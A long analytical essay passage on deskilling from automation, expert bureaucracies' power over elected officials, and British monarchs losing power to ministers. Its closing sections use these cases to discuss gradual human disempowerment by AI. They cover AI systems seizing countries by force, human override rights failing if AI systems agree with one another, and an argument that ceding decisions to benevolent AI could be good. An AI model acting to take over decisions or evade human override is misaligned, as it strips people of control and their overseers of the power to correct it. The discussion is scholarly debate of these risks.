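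Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time in which to forget something practised for decades. The researchers suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. This loss of effort has the same result for the patient as a loss of skill, but a doctor could probably reverse it much more quickly.

### Studies that found no loss

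Later work has not reproduced the Polish result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these differences was significant. The odds of finding one after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure in the Polish study was 0.69, which is below that range, but the Polish estimate's own range (0.53 to 0.89) overlaps with it.

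The Norwegian study is better designed for this question because its three phases were planned in advance and the AI was removed completely. But it is small and included only polyps of at least 5 mm. Much of the help AI gives in colonoscopy is with small growths, so the study would not show a loss of skill at finding the smallest ones.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline. They studied 4,712 matched patients at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept a higher detection rate without AI. These doctors moved between rooms with and without AI, so they never stopped practising without it. In their 2026 *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers said studies of this question differ too much in length, patients and method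 for a definite conclusion.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, similarly concludes that the evidence that relying on AI harms performance comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The review's nine main studies don't include the Norwegian trial, which would have further weakened the case for lost skill.

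A few months of using AI probably does little lasting damage to the skills of experienced doctors who still do some of the work by hand. None of these studies examined doctors who used AI for every examination for ten years. The pilots come closer to that situation, and their results were worse.

### Skills that novices never learn

All these people learned their work before automation took over part of it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. She thought people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that without practical exercises they would neither understand nor remember much of what they heard in a classroom. Casner and colleagues give a similar warning. The pilots they studied kept their hand-flying skills because they had once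 learned them thoroughly, so pilots may no longer keep these skills if airlines cut back on that training.

A profession can lose a skill even if none of its members forgets it. The experts retire, and their successors never learn the skill because AI does the simple work that beginners used to practise on.

The Norwegian study provides some evidence on people still learning. Seven of its doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. With AI, the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. After the AI was removed, the share was 36.3%, which was not clearly better or worse than at the start once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients and other factors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in this last phase, and the study had no group that learned without AI over the same period. It also provides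 no evidence about complete beginners, because every participant had already done at least 100 colonoscopies.

### Why firms may stop training people

Employers could avoid this problem by continuing to train people, but each may have good reason not to. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year. She checks documents and drafts simple contracts, work the firm would otherwise pay someone else $60,000 to do. Training her therefore costs the firm nothing, and after four years she is an expert.

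Suppose an AI system can do the same routine work for $10,000 a year. Giving the work to the trainee then costs the firm an extra $50,000 a year, or $200,000 over the four years. Once trained, she will bring whichever firm employs her $300,000 more than her pay over the rest of her career, so the firms as a group still gain $100,000 by training her.

But half of all trainees move to another firm as soon as they qualify, so the firm that pays for the training can expect only $150,000 of the $300,000 and loses an average of $50,000 on each trainee. It stops hiring them and plans to recruit experts from its rivals, who are making the same calculation. Before AI, losing trainees to rivals was annoying but didn't discourage training, because the training cost nothing.

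The trainee could still be hired if she accepted $12,500 a year less, which would cover the firm's loss, but she would have to be able to afford it and believe that expert jobs would still exist when she qualified. Firms could also require trainees who leave early to repay part of the cost. If an AI tutor cut her training from four years to two, training her would cost $100,000 and the firm would hire her. Whether AI destroys apprenticeships in this example depends on whether the firm saves more by replacing trainees with AI or by using AI to train them faster.

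If hiring does stop, the effects take a long time to appear. Take a profession of 3,000 experts whose careers last 30 years, with 100 people joining and 100 retiring each year. Ten years after the last recruit joins, 2,000 experts remain, and their average experience has risen from 15 years to 20. A client who judged the profession by its members' experience would think it had improved. Twenty years later no experts remain, and long before then few are left to teach a new generation.

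If AI is good enough by then to do the work without experts, clients may not miss the experts, even though they may still need them to judge the work. The firm in the example pays for trainees only as future workers, so it has no reason to count the value of people who could tell a client that the AI system's contract was bad.

### Getting a skill back

A lost skill is easiest to recover when someone has written it down fully and other people still use it. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to have made it unnecessary. The Academy brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could interfere with satellite signals. The method still worked, and textbooks still explained it.

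Fogbank, a classified material used in an American nuclear warhead, was much harder. The United States had stopped making it, and when it needed more in the 2000s, few records of the process remained and most of the people who had worked on it had left. Relearning the process took years and delayed the refurbishment of the warhead. Part of the trouble was that the original makers had not fully understood their own process. It had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern purification removed. Better records might not have helped with that, because nobody had known the impurity mattered.

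Skills of judgement are probably more like Fogbank than celestial navigation, because they are hard to write down. An experienced steward may sense that a set of accounts is wrong before he can say why, so he can't write down all the signs he relies on.

Practice on a simulator can restore some skills, but Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Training for such faults therefore has to teach general ways of solving problems. This may be why retraining did not help the pilots in the instrument tests. Casner and colleagues suggest that retraining covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for strange ones.

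### When lost skills don't matter

Most lost skills, such as making one's own clothes, matter little. If airports stopped using radio beacons, pilots would have no reason to remember how to tune them. People can also use the time they save to learn other things. A programmer who writes less code may get better at describing what a program should do and testing whether it does, and those skills are closer to what a master needs.

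Bainbridge cites some support for this. In one study, pilots reported planning more with an autopilot when the aircraft itself was in trouble, perhaps because it freed them to think about other things. But they reported planning less deeply with it when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal. So they used the chance automation gave them to think ahead only some of the time. The mind-wandering in the 747 simulator suggests the same.

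This optimism is misplaced when the master needs the old skill at short notice. For example, a pilot whose instruments fail can't wait for someone who remembers how to fly without them.

Direction also fails when the master has lost the skill used to check the servant and nothing has replaced it. Someone who has forgotten long division can still check a calculator with a rough estimate or a second calculator. Without either, they may accept an answer that is ten times too large.

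Using an AI adviser does not automatically teach people to judge its advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, now an old model. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly better than the 74% scored by those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In other studies in the review, wrong suggestions from AI made doctors much less accurate and misled even doctors trained to use AI. These doctors had learned medicine in the ordinary way, so their trouble telling good advice from bad did not come from lost skill. People who had never learned to diagnose would presumably find it harder still.

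Grey and Segerie use "enfeeblement" in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) to describe what happens as people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. Whether a case counts as enfeeblement depends on which skill is lost. A landowner who can no longer add up her rents has lost little if she still questions the totals, but much more if she no longer knows what to ask for.

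## Elected officials and expert bureaucracies

Many politicians have never known what to ask their officials, whereas a landowner who no longer knows what to ask her steward has usually lost that knowledge over many years. A new finance minister may never have assessed a tax bill, while her officials have done little else for twenty years and will still be there after the next election. She has the right to give them orders, but most of what she knows about the tax system comes from them.

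### The amateur and the expert

Max Weber, on whose work Aghion and Tirole built, gave the classic account of this relationship in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of his *Economy and Society* (1922). He compared the political master to "a dilettante facing the expert" and thought this was true of every kind of master, including voters, parliaments, elected presidents and kings. According to Weber, even Frederick the Great, an absolute monarch, could not get serfdom abolished in Prussia, because officials ignored his angry decrees as the passing ideas of an amateur.

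Weber argued that officials add to this advantage by keeping what they know secret. Diplomats and generals need some secrecy, but he thought officials defended it far beyond those areas. He also thought they resist a parliament's attempts to find things out for itself, because they prefer "a poorly informed, and hence powerless, parliament". The capable manager in Aghion and Tirole's model keeps quiet for much the same reason, although he doesn't stop his boss from asking other people.

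If officials are powerful because the master hears only from them, a master with other sources should have more control. Weber thought a constitutional king often influenced the administration more than an absolute one, because public criticism helped him check what the experts told him. Rulers also brought experts together in councils so that they would limit one another's power. Officials can also lack expertise. Weber thought firms knew more about their own business than the authorities did, because a firm loses money when it gets its figures wrong and an official usually doesn't.

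Weber wanted the German parliament to be able to investigate the administration for itself. Both the Weimar constitution and the postwar one gave it that right, as *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities* explains. Today the parliament must set up an inquiry if a quarter of its members ask for one, and the committee can summon witnesses and put them under oath, according to the Bundestag's *Committees of inquiry*. The minority's right to demand an inquiry matters because the majority normally supports the government and has little wish to embarrass it. An inquiry can obtain a ministry's files, but its members still have to know enough to see what is wrong in them.

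Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, stress that Weber's bureaucracy is an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified model to compare real cases with. His account therefore does not show how much power officials actually had. Weber called the power of a fully developed bureaucracy "overtowering" under normal conditions, but he denied that officials were powerful merely because they were indispensable, and he left open whether their power was growing.

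### A bureau that names its price

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen modeled how officials' private knowledge affects the size of their budgets. In his model, a government bureau is the only supplier of a service and the only party that knows its cost. The head of the bureau wants the largest budget he can get, because his pay, staff and prestige tend to grow with it. He also knows how much the legislature values the service. He offers a fixed amount of the service for a fixed budget, and the legislature can only accept or refuse.

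Suppose, with invented figures, that a bureau builds roads at $12 million a mile. The legislature values *Q* miles at 20*Q* − *Q*² million dollars, so each extra mile is worth less to it than the one before. It would do best with four miles, which are worth $64 million and cost $48 million. But the bureau offers only two options, eight miles for $96 million or no road at all. Eight miles are worth $96 million to the legislature, so accepting leaves it no better or worse off than refusing. It ends up with twice as much road as it would have chosen. Niskanen's own equations give the same doubling whenever costs limit the bureau.

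The political scientists Gary Miller and Terry Moe objected in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983) that Niskanen's result depends on a passive legislature. His legislature has formal authority, but it lets the bureau learn how much the legislature would pay and then make a single offer. A more active legislature could hide what it would pay and ask for a list of prices.

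In the road example, suppose the legislature asks for a price per mile and decides how many miles to buy. If the bureau truthfully quotes $12 million, the legislature buys four miles and the bureau gets $48 million. If the bureau claims that a mile costs $14 million, the legislature buys only three and the budget falls to $42 million. So a bureau that wants a large budget does best to tell the truth, even though no legislator can check its costs.

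The bureau's knowledge can still harm the legislature. Niskanen later accepted that officials may care less about the total budget than about what is left after paying for the service. A bureau like that would quote $16 million a mile, sell two miles for $32 million and have $8 million left to spend as it liked. The legislature would then have too little road instead of too much, and its gain would fall from $16 million to $4 million. A quote from a private road builder would reveal the overcharge.

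How much the legislature loses therefore depends heavily on whether it knows how to set the terms. Experienced members are more likely to know how, and several American states have in effect tested what happens without them.

### When experienced legislators had to leave

In the early 1990s, 21 states limited how long people could serve in their legislatures, and 15 still had these limits in 2011. The limits removed the most experienced legislators and left the agencies' career officials in place. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reports that 60% of the members of Michigan's lower house were new in 1998.

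For *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (2006), Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002. Term limits had almost no effect on the kinds of people who won office. But the survey answers indicated that governors and the bureaucracy had more power over legislation in states with term limits, while party leaders and committee chairs had less. An earlier book by Carey, Niemi and Powell suggested that power was moving to governors and possibly to the legislature's own staff.

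Surveys like these record only what legislators believe, and states with term limits may already have had strong governors. Wikisum's *Carey, Moncrief, Niemi, and Powell*, anonymous student notes on a 2003 version of the 50-state study, raises this objection and puts the response rate at 40%. The notes also seem to record no real change for bureaucrats, while the published article does record one. They are a weak source, but they suggest the survey evidence is firmer for governors than for bureaucrats.

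Budgets give a more direct measure. Cain and Kousser (2004), in *Adapting to Term Limits*, studied California, where a 1990 ballot measure limited members to six years in the lower house and eight in the upper. They measured how far the final figure differed from the governor's proposal on each line of spending for health care, higher education and business services. For example, the governor proposed about $1.78 million for teaching at a state law college, and the final figure was about $1.98 million.

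A legislature may also change a governor's budget less because it agrees with the governor more. Cain and Kousser therefore compared the budget from 1980 with the one from 2000, when Democrats held both the legislature and the governorship, and the budget from 1987 with the one from 1997, when a Democratic legislature faced a Republican governor. In both pairs, the legislature changed the budget about half as much after term limits as before. It also ordered fewer audits of state agencies and asked them for less information about their spending.

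Term limits may not be the only cause. The ballot measure that imposed them also cut spending on the legislature's staff, and most of the cuts fell on its professional, nonpartisan experts. California's legislature therefore lost experienced members and expert staff at about the same time, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two losses.

*Legislatures Under Stress* (Kousser 2025), a set of slides for state legislators, gives similar figures for six states, showing the percentage by which each legislature changed the governor's request.

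| State | Term limits | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | 16.2 | 6.7 |
| Colorado | Yes | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| Oregon | Yes | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Maine | Yes | 26.5 | 19.2 |
| Illinois | No | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| New Mexico | No | 2.1 | 5.1 |

All four legislatures with term limits changed less in the later period, and both without them changed more. This makes it less likely that legislatures everywhere were becoming more passive. But the comparison group has only two states, and both changed very little in the earlier period. An older pair of figures for Maine in the same data, 29.1 and 28.2, would mean almost no drop there.

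The results also differed between some spending areas. California's legislature changed 26.8% of the health care request before term limits and only 3.6% afterwards, while the figure for higher education stayed at just under 10%. Oregon had the same pattern. Maine's legislature, however, changed less of the higher education request after term limits and more of the health care request, so the data don't consistently show that inexperienced legislators give up first on the most complicated subjects.

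In his 2005 book on term limits, as summarised in Wikisum's *Kousser*, Kousser treats the budget as a bargain between legislators and the governor in which patience is an advantage. Legislators who will soon leave are less willing to prolong the talks, and new ones are worse at judging how long the governor will hold out.

### Did the officials gain as well?

When a legislature stops changing the governor's budget, it has lost influence to another elected master, which is different from both of them losing it to unelected officials. These officials draft much of what a governor proposes, but the budget figures don't show how closely she directs them.

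One committee chair in California's Senate told Cain and Kousser's team, "The bureaucracies know that they can wait us out." She said officials stalled on legislators' instructions or failed to carry them out because they knew those legislators would soon be gone. Officials could do this without knowing more than she did, because they had longer careers.

*Limiting More Than Terms?* (Hardwick, 2024) reviews several studies suggesting that agencies gain influence when legislators are constrained. One found that after Michigan introduced term limits, fewer of its legislators thought overseeing agencies was part of their job. Another found that agencies request a larger share of bills in states where legislators face term limits or have few resources, which gives agency officials more say in the options legislators consider. Boushey and McGrath (2016) also cite growing evidence that weaker legislatures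 give the executive branch a larger role in making policy.

Hardwick also surveyed the heads of state agencies in 2016. Those in states with term limits had about as much general contact with legislators as those elsewhere, but less contact in which either side sought information from the other. One might expect more such contact if new legislators relied heavily on officials to teach them. However, only 110 of the 793 agency heads gave complete answers, so the result is fairly uncertain.

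Niemi and Rulison found no clear evidence that legislatures with term limits pass different kinds of laws, or worse ones. Perhaps officials and legislators mostly wanted the same things, so it made little difference who decided. Or the differences may lie in details that researchers didn't measure. Legislatures also responded to term limits by training new members and hiring more experienced staff. Butcher interviewed 101 state legislators for *Testing the Limit* (2020) and concluded that legislatures had largely adapted.

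California's legislature did carry out one successful investigation after term limits, into the state's insurance commissioner, Charles Quackenbush. But Cain and Kousser think it succeeded because of the skills of particular legislators, and the next group might not have them.

### Letting other people raise the alarm

A legislature can audit its agencies less without losing control of them. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that people who think the US Congress neglects its agencies are looking for the wrong kind of supervision. They compared audits, hearings and routine inspections to police patrols, because legislators check a sample of what agencies do to find or deter misconduct. Congress can also rely on what they called fire alarms. It gives citizens and interest groups ways to see what an agency is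 doing, challenge its decisions and take complaints to the courts or to Congress, and it responds when they complain.

Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators respond to complaints from the people affected, saves members of Congress from spending time on decisions that bother nobody and earns them credit from voters whose problems they solve. It also requires less expertise. A senator who can't follow a mine safety agency's technical reports can still understand a miners' union when it tells her that the inspectors have stopped coming. Agency officials find it harder to keep her ignorant, because the miners don't depend on the agency to know whether inspectors came.

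But an alarm works only if someone notices the harm and is organised enough to complain. A factory owner knows at once when an agency fines him too heavily, but the people downstream may never learn that the agency set a pollution limit too high, or may fall ill years later without knowing why. An agency that hears mainly from factory owners could become lenient without any legislator wanting that. Some alarms are also false, and a legislator needs some knowledge of the subject, or an adviser who has it, to tell which.

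McCubbins and Schwartz argued their case more than they measured it. When complaints and interventions are rare, bureaucrats may be obeying because they fear setting off an alarm, or nobody may be watching them. As with the captain who never contradicts his pilots, the test is what happens when elected politicians start to want something else.

### New people at the top

*The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), by Dan Wood and Richard Waterman, tracked the output of seven federal agencies, such as how often they took enforcement action, through the last years of Jimmy Carter's presidency and the first years of Ronald Reagan's. Reagan wanted much less regulation than Carter had. All seven agencies responded to political pressure, and the most important means of control was the appointment of new agency heads, a power the president and the Senate share. New laws, budget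 changes, reorganisations and signals from Congress mattered less.

Weber thought a bureaucracy would work smoothly for anyone who gained control of it, and that an enemy who occupied a country needed only to change the top officials. Bismarck had made his ministers thoroughly dependent on him as chancellor, and he was surprised that they carried on calmly after he resigned, as if he had been just another replaceable official.

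An appointee works in the agency every day, reads its files and influences who gets promoted, so she is better placed than a legislator to notice when officials ignore an order. She can tell her staff to bring fewer cases without understanding every one.

That also limits what the study can establish. The number of inspections is easy to count and fairly easy to change, but it is much harder for an appointee to judge whether inspectors look for the right things. An agency could carry out as many inspections as she wants while its experts still control what inspectors look for. Reagan's appointees were also unusually determined to change what their agencies did, so a less committed president might have had less effect.

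Wood's *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (1988) found that the Environmental Protection Agency did not follow the Reagan administration's wish for less enforcement. Wood concluded that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency with ample resources and a strong commitment to using them, and that the agency's output can even move in the opposite direction to what they want.

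### The decisions that officials end up making

Officials probably gain most of their real authority over details, estimates and timing. A minister may decide that the country needs a new railway, but her officials estimate the cost, work out the possible routes and tell her how long it will take. If they dislike the project, they can let it wait until she leaves the post. They also make hundreds of smaller, less public decisions that affect what she can choose and what eventually gets built.

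Expert bureaucracies have much less control over large choices whose results other people can see. Reagan's appointees could change how many cases most agencies brought, and a legislature that compares prices can avoid paying for twice as much road as it wants. Even after California's legislature lost its experienced members and many of its expert staff, it kept changing the governor's budget, though only about half as much as before.

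Officials' authority stayed limited partly because politicians could get information from people outside the agency. Politicians could also hire their own experts, as the US Congress did when it rebuilt its expertise in the 1970s, and they could replace the people in charge without too much disruption. A minister can dismiss the head of her tax department, for example, because other people know how to run one. Weber thought monarchs had a stronger hold over officials than over feudal lords because ambitious candidates were always ready to take an inconvenient official's place.

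## Monarchs who reign but do not rule

British monarchs still have the legal right to choose their ministers. But by the middle of the nineteenth century they could no longer choose freely, because they needed ministers who could win votes in the House of Commons. Today the monarch appoints whoever commands a majority there and formally approves every bill Parliament passes. Over about 150 years, real authority moved to the crown's servants, though monarchs kept most of their formal authority.

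### How the British crown lost control

A king with enough income of his own could govern without Parliament. Charles I did so for eleven years. James II's only Parliament granted him a large income for life in 1685, and he sent it home before the end of the year. In 1688 the Dutch prince William of Orange invaded, James fled, and William and his wife Mary took the throne. In 1690 Parliament granted William the customs duties, one of the crown's main sources of income, for only four years. It had also barred the crown from raising taxes, or keeping an army in peacetime, without its consent. William was fighting an expensive war against France, so he had to keep asking for money, and Parliament has met every year since.

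The crown needed servants who could persuade the Commons to grant it money. Robert Walpole, the chief minister from 1721 to 1742, was good at this, partly because he could reward members with crown jobs and pensions. Ministers like him were hard to replace. In February 1746 George II was taking advice from two politicians outside his government, and his ministers resigned together in protest. The two outsiders tried to form a government but gave up after about two days because too few people would support them. The king had to take his old ministers back on their terms, since nobody else could get him the votes he needed. By resigning together, the ministers had formed what Emerson would call a coalition.

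The crown later recovered some of its power. In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot describes how Lord North, George III's minister, hated the war against the American colonies but continued it because the king wanted it. Bagehot thought the king's will counted for so much between 1762 and 1784 because governments were weak and parties divided.

The recovery didn't last. Parliament cut the number of jobs and pensions the crown could hand out, and the Reform Act of 1832 gave more people the vote and abolished many seats that a few patrons had controlled. In November 1834 William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government and brought in Robert Peel, who called an election. Peel's party gained seats but fell short of a majority, and he resigned in April 1835 after repeated defeats in the Commons. The king had to take Melbourne back, and no British monarch has dismissed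 a government since.

The royal veto fell out of use much earlier. Queen Anne last used it on 11 March 1708, when she followed her ministers' advice and refused assent to a bill to set up a militia in Scotland. A French invasion fleet was on its way there, and the ministers feared the militia would be disloyal. Later monarchs could often get their way without a veto. In 1801 George III made it clear that he would never accept Catholics in Parliament, and his prime minister, William Pitt, resigned without getting a bill to admit them as far as royal assent. The date of the last veto is therefore a poor guide to when the crown lost control.

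By Victoria's reign, following ministers' advice had become a convention, a rule that politicians treat as binding although no court enforces it.

### What the monarch had left

Bagehot wrote that the Queen would have to "sign her own death-warrant" if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her. He said she had three rights: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. He thought a wise king would want no others, because a long reign would give him more experience than most of his ministers.

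These rights give the monarch a chance to form a contrary view and put it to someone with power, but no way to enforce it. Even the chance may be worth little. George III used to read some official papers before he signed them, until Lord Thurlow told him this was nonsense because he could not understand them. Bagehot expected most hereditary monarchs to have ordinary ability at best, and thought they would usually be wisest to do nothing.

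He also thought the monarchy served as a disguise that let the real rulers change without most people noticing. He accepted that this secrecy was a defect in theory, since people cannot judge a power they do not know about. Nobody had written an authoritative account of what the Queen could still do. The ceremonies, signatures and titles that reassured the public also made it hard to see how far real authority had moved.

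### Why the change did little harm

The transfer of power from the crown to ministers probably turned out well mainly because ministers could lose that power at an election. But most people waited a long time to benefit. Even after 1832, only about one adult man in five in England and Wales could vote, and everyone else gained a say over ministers only as later Parliaments extended the vote.

British monarchs also benefited, because after 1688 they did not have to fear execution and Parliament kept paying for the royal household. That security gave them less reason to fight for their powers. The slow pace of change also helped, because people could see how each new arrangement worked and sometimes reverse it, as George III did.

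Ministers had a selfish reason to keep paying the monarch, who was still useful to them. Bagehot believed that most people obeyed the Queen far more readily than they would obey a constitution, so a government acting in her name was stronger.

Walpole also had a base outside the palace, as did Pelham, who led the ministers of 1746. Both had followers in the Commons whom the king could not dismiss. Such a base helps a servant take power, but it does not ensure that he will use that power well or that the master will be safe. The Frankish mayors of the palace began as managers of the royal household and built up estates and armies of their own. For decades they ruled in the name of kings who had little power. In 751 one of them, Pepin, got the pope's approval to become king himself. He no longer needed a king to give him legitimacy, and he sent the last of those kings to a monastery.

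Japan's emperors kept the throne through nearly seven centuries of mostly military rule, in part because they granted the shoguns, who held power, their title. But this role did not guarantee the emperors an income. Go-Kashiwabara became emperor in 1500 but had to wait until 1521 for his enthronement ceremony because there was no money for it.

### Whether a reserve power survives use

Many modern monarchs have reserve powers, which are rights to intervene in emergencies. Because monarchs rarely use these powers, it is hard to tell which still work.

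On 23 February 1981, about 200 armed Civil Guards seized the lower house of Spain's parliament, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos, who was commander-in-chief under the constitution, telephoned the regional commanders. After one the next morning, he appeared on television in uniform and announced that he had ordered them to defend the constitutional order. The coup collapsed later that day.

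King Juan Carlos's order worked because officers were willing to obey it. He had trained at the military academies, many officers respected him as the successor General Franco had chosen, and the coup plotters themselves claimed to be acting for him. He had also held far wider powers until the constitution of 1978, so his authority had had little time to fade. After the coup failed, he kept his formal powers and became more popular.

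In 1990, King Baudouin of Belgium refused on grounds of conscience to sign a law allowing abortion, and asked the government to find a way round the problem. The government declared him unable to reign, using a clause intended for other situations, and the ministers signed the law themselves. Parliament restored him to his functions about two days later. He kept the right to approve laws, but his refusal did not stop this one from taking effect.

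In 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg said he would not approve a law allowing euthanasia. Parliament amended the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval, leaving him only the duty to formally announce them. The euthanasia law took effect in 2009.

Juan Carlos used his power to defend an elected parliament, while Baudouin and Henri obstructed theirs. Monarchs and their representatives can also use reserve powers against an elected government. In November 1975 Sir John Kerr, the Queen's representative in Australia, dismissed the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, after the upper house had blocked his budget. Whitlam's opponents won the election a month later by a wide margin, and Kerr's successors still have the power he used. William IV also dismissed his prime minister, in 1834, but the voters did not back him.

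In both Spain and Australia, the people with real power were divided, and the holder of the formal authority could decide the outcome. Bagehot noticed something similar in the choice of a prime minister. When one party had a clear majority and a clear leader, the Queen had to accept him, but when the parties were split, she sometimes had a real choice. Baudouin and Henri, by contrast, faced united governments with majorities behind them.

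Rulers can also lose a power by not using it. Bagehot recalls that when Queen Victoria tried to grant lifetime seats in the House of Lords that heirs would not inherit, the Lords replied that she had lost this power by long disuse. Humans' right to override AI systems could fail for similar reasons the first time they tried to use it, particularly if all the systems agreed with one another.

### Humanity as the monarch

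Several writers have compared humanity's future under AI to the fate of kings. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who helped make the gradual disempowerment argument, asked how kings who once owned everything had become figureheads with little freedom to act and only a small share of the wealth. He feared that humans might end up as the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they did not understand. They might own it on paper, but they would neither produce anything nor decide what happened, so it was unclear whether anyone would respect their property. He admitted he had no conclusive argument that humans would eventually lose even a small income.

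*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that criticises Duvenaud and his colleagues, drew a comment objecting that kings did not lose power smoothly. Charles I and Louis XVI of France were beheaded, and the commenter argued that later British kings gave way politely because they had learned from this. The closer parallel, on this view, would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the rest surrendering. The objection is right about how the process began, since even the settlement of 1688 rested on an invading army. But George II took his ministers back in 1746 because no one else could run the Commons for him, not because of force, and this is the kind of dependence Duvenaud has in mind.

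Another commenter argued that medieval kings were weaker than they looked, because they relied on the great landowners, who could remove a king they disliked. If so, kings later lost some power that they had only recently gained.

### Who would play the electorate

In Britain, power passed from the monarch to ministers who answered to a growing number of people. If AI systems took over from humanity as a whole, voters would be in the monarch's position. They could still vote, but if the systems drafted the laws, ran the services and explained the results, their votes would have about as little effect as the Queen's signature. Other AI systems could hold the ruling ones to account, but they would have no obvious reason to do so on behalf of humans.

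*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that leaders of governments and AI companies would keep their formal power and could use it, provided their AI systems were truthful and served them faithfully. Such systems would warn them if they were about to lose control. The essay therefore considers extreme concentration of power among humans the most plausible danger if AI systems do as their owners wish. Jan Kulveit, another of the researchers behind the gradual disempowerment argument, answered with the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office, whose predecessors began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, but now they have almost no say. Kulveit thought that people nominally in charge of an institution often serve it more than they direct it.

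The British example supports Kulveit on one point, that officials can keep collecting money in a king's name long after he has lost control of it. But the king lost that control to people with interests of their own, and Kulveit's critic can fairly ask who would take control from the owners of AI systems if those systems wanted only what their owners wanted.

### What would keep the allowance paid

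Duvenaud believes states treated people well because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says in the 80,000 Hours interview. One comment on the critical essay notes that someone who can still work can recover from the theft of their savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. People who lived on income from AI would be in the pensioner's position.

The essay replies that humans would own the assets that produced this income. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. This would probably work for as long as the state enforced it. But the British monarch's income has depended on Parliament finding the monarchy useful and cheap, and supporting humans might not stay cheap. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period followed by a harder one, in which land or energy becomes scarce and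 others begin to see an acre set aside for a few humans as a criminal waste.

Humans might still have legitimacy to offer, as Japan's emperors did. If AI systems or the people running them needed a human signature before anyone would obey, they would have a reason to keep the signatories content. That reason would disappear if they found a substitute for the signature, as Pepin did.

Matthew Barnett offers a more cheerful comparison in a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He points out that the aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that few people regret it. Total wealth grew, so individual aristocrats did not have to become worse off, and most other people gained. Duvenaud uses the same aristocrats as a warning and believes they ended up slightly poorer. Their fortunes varied. Landowners with coal or city property often grew very rich, while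 many who lived on farm rents had to sell their estates after grain prices fell in the 1870s.

Barnett's point about everyone else is harder to apply to AI. People today approve of the aristocracy's decline largely because the people who gained from it mattered too. It is unsettled whether AI systems have interests that count morally. If they don't, their gains cannot make up for human losses in the same way.

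### Whether a loyal servant's rule is a loss

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if the allowance is safe and the AI systems really do want what is good for people, handing decisions to them could be a very good outcome, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It says refusing could even be "a grave mistake". The essay compares human decision-makers to a ten-year-old in charge of important choices, and holds that what matters is whether the decisions are good for people and what they would have wanted.

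Bagehot's contemporaries judged royal influence by its results. Liberal politicians had dreaded George III's hidden influence, and one of them, Charles James Fox, blamed it on "an infernal spirit". Their successors believed that Victoria and Albert also had great influence behind the scenes, but were grateful for it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to both. In *Republicanism* (1997), he holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. The slave of a kindly master may always do as he pleases, but he is still unfree, because he can do so only while the master allows it. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to argue that today's AI subjects its users to domination. The paper draws on both Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner for the claim that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes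 with them.

By Pettit's standard, people under a benevolent AI system would lose their freedom as soon as it could overrule them at will, even if it never used that power. The monarch is in a better position because, although Parliament can take away her powers or even her throne, voters and courts limit what its members can do. The AI system's lack of an electorate therefore matters to Pettit even if it makes excellent decisions.

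Critics such as the philosopher Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. They argue that a gentle giant who could crush a village, but almost certainly never will, takes very little freedom from the villagers. Pettit's view may also imply that everyone is unfree, since a large enough group of neighbours could overpower any one person. Pettit can answer that laws and customs make such a group hard to assemble and deter people from joining it, whereas nothing outside the giant restrains him.

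The two views differ less in practice than in theory. Someone who cares only about outcomes still needs to know that the servant will stay loyal, and a master who can no longer judge the servant's work has little way of finding out. If the servant's loyalty were certain, someone who cares only about outcomes would accept such a servant, but Pettit would not.

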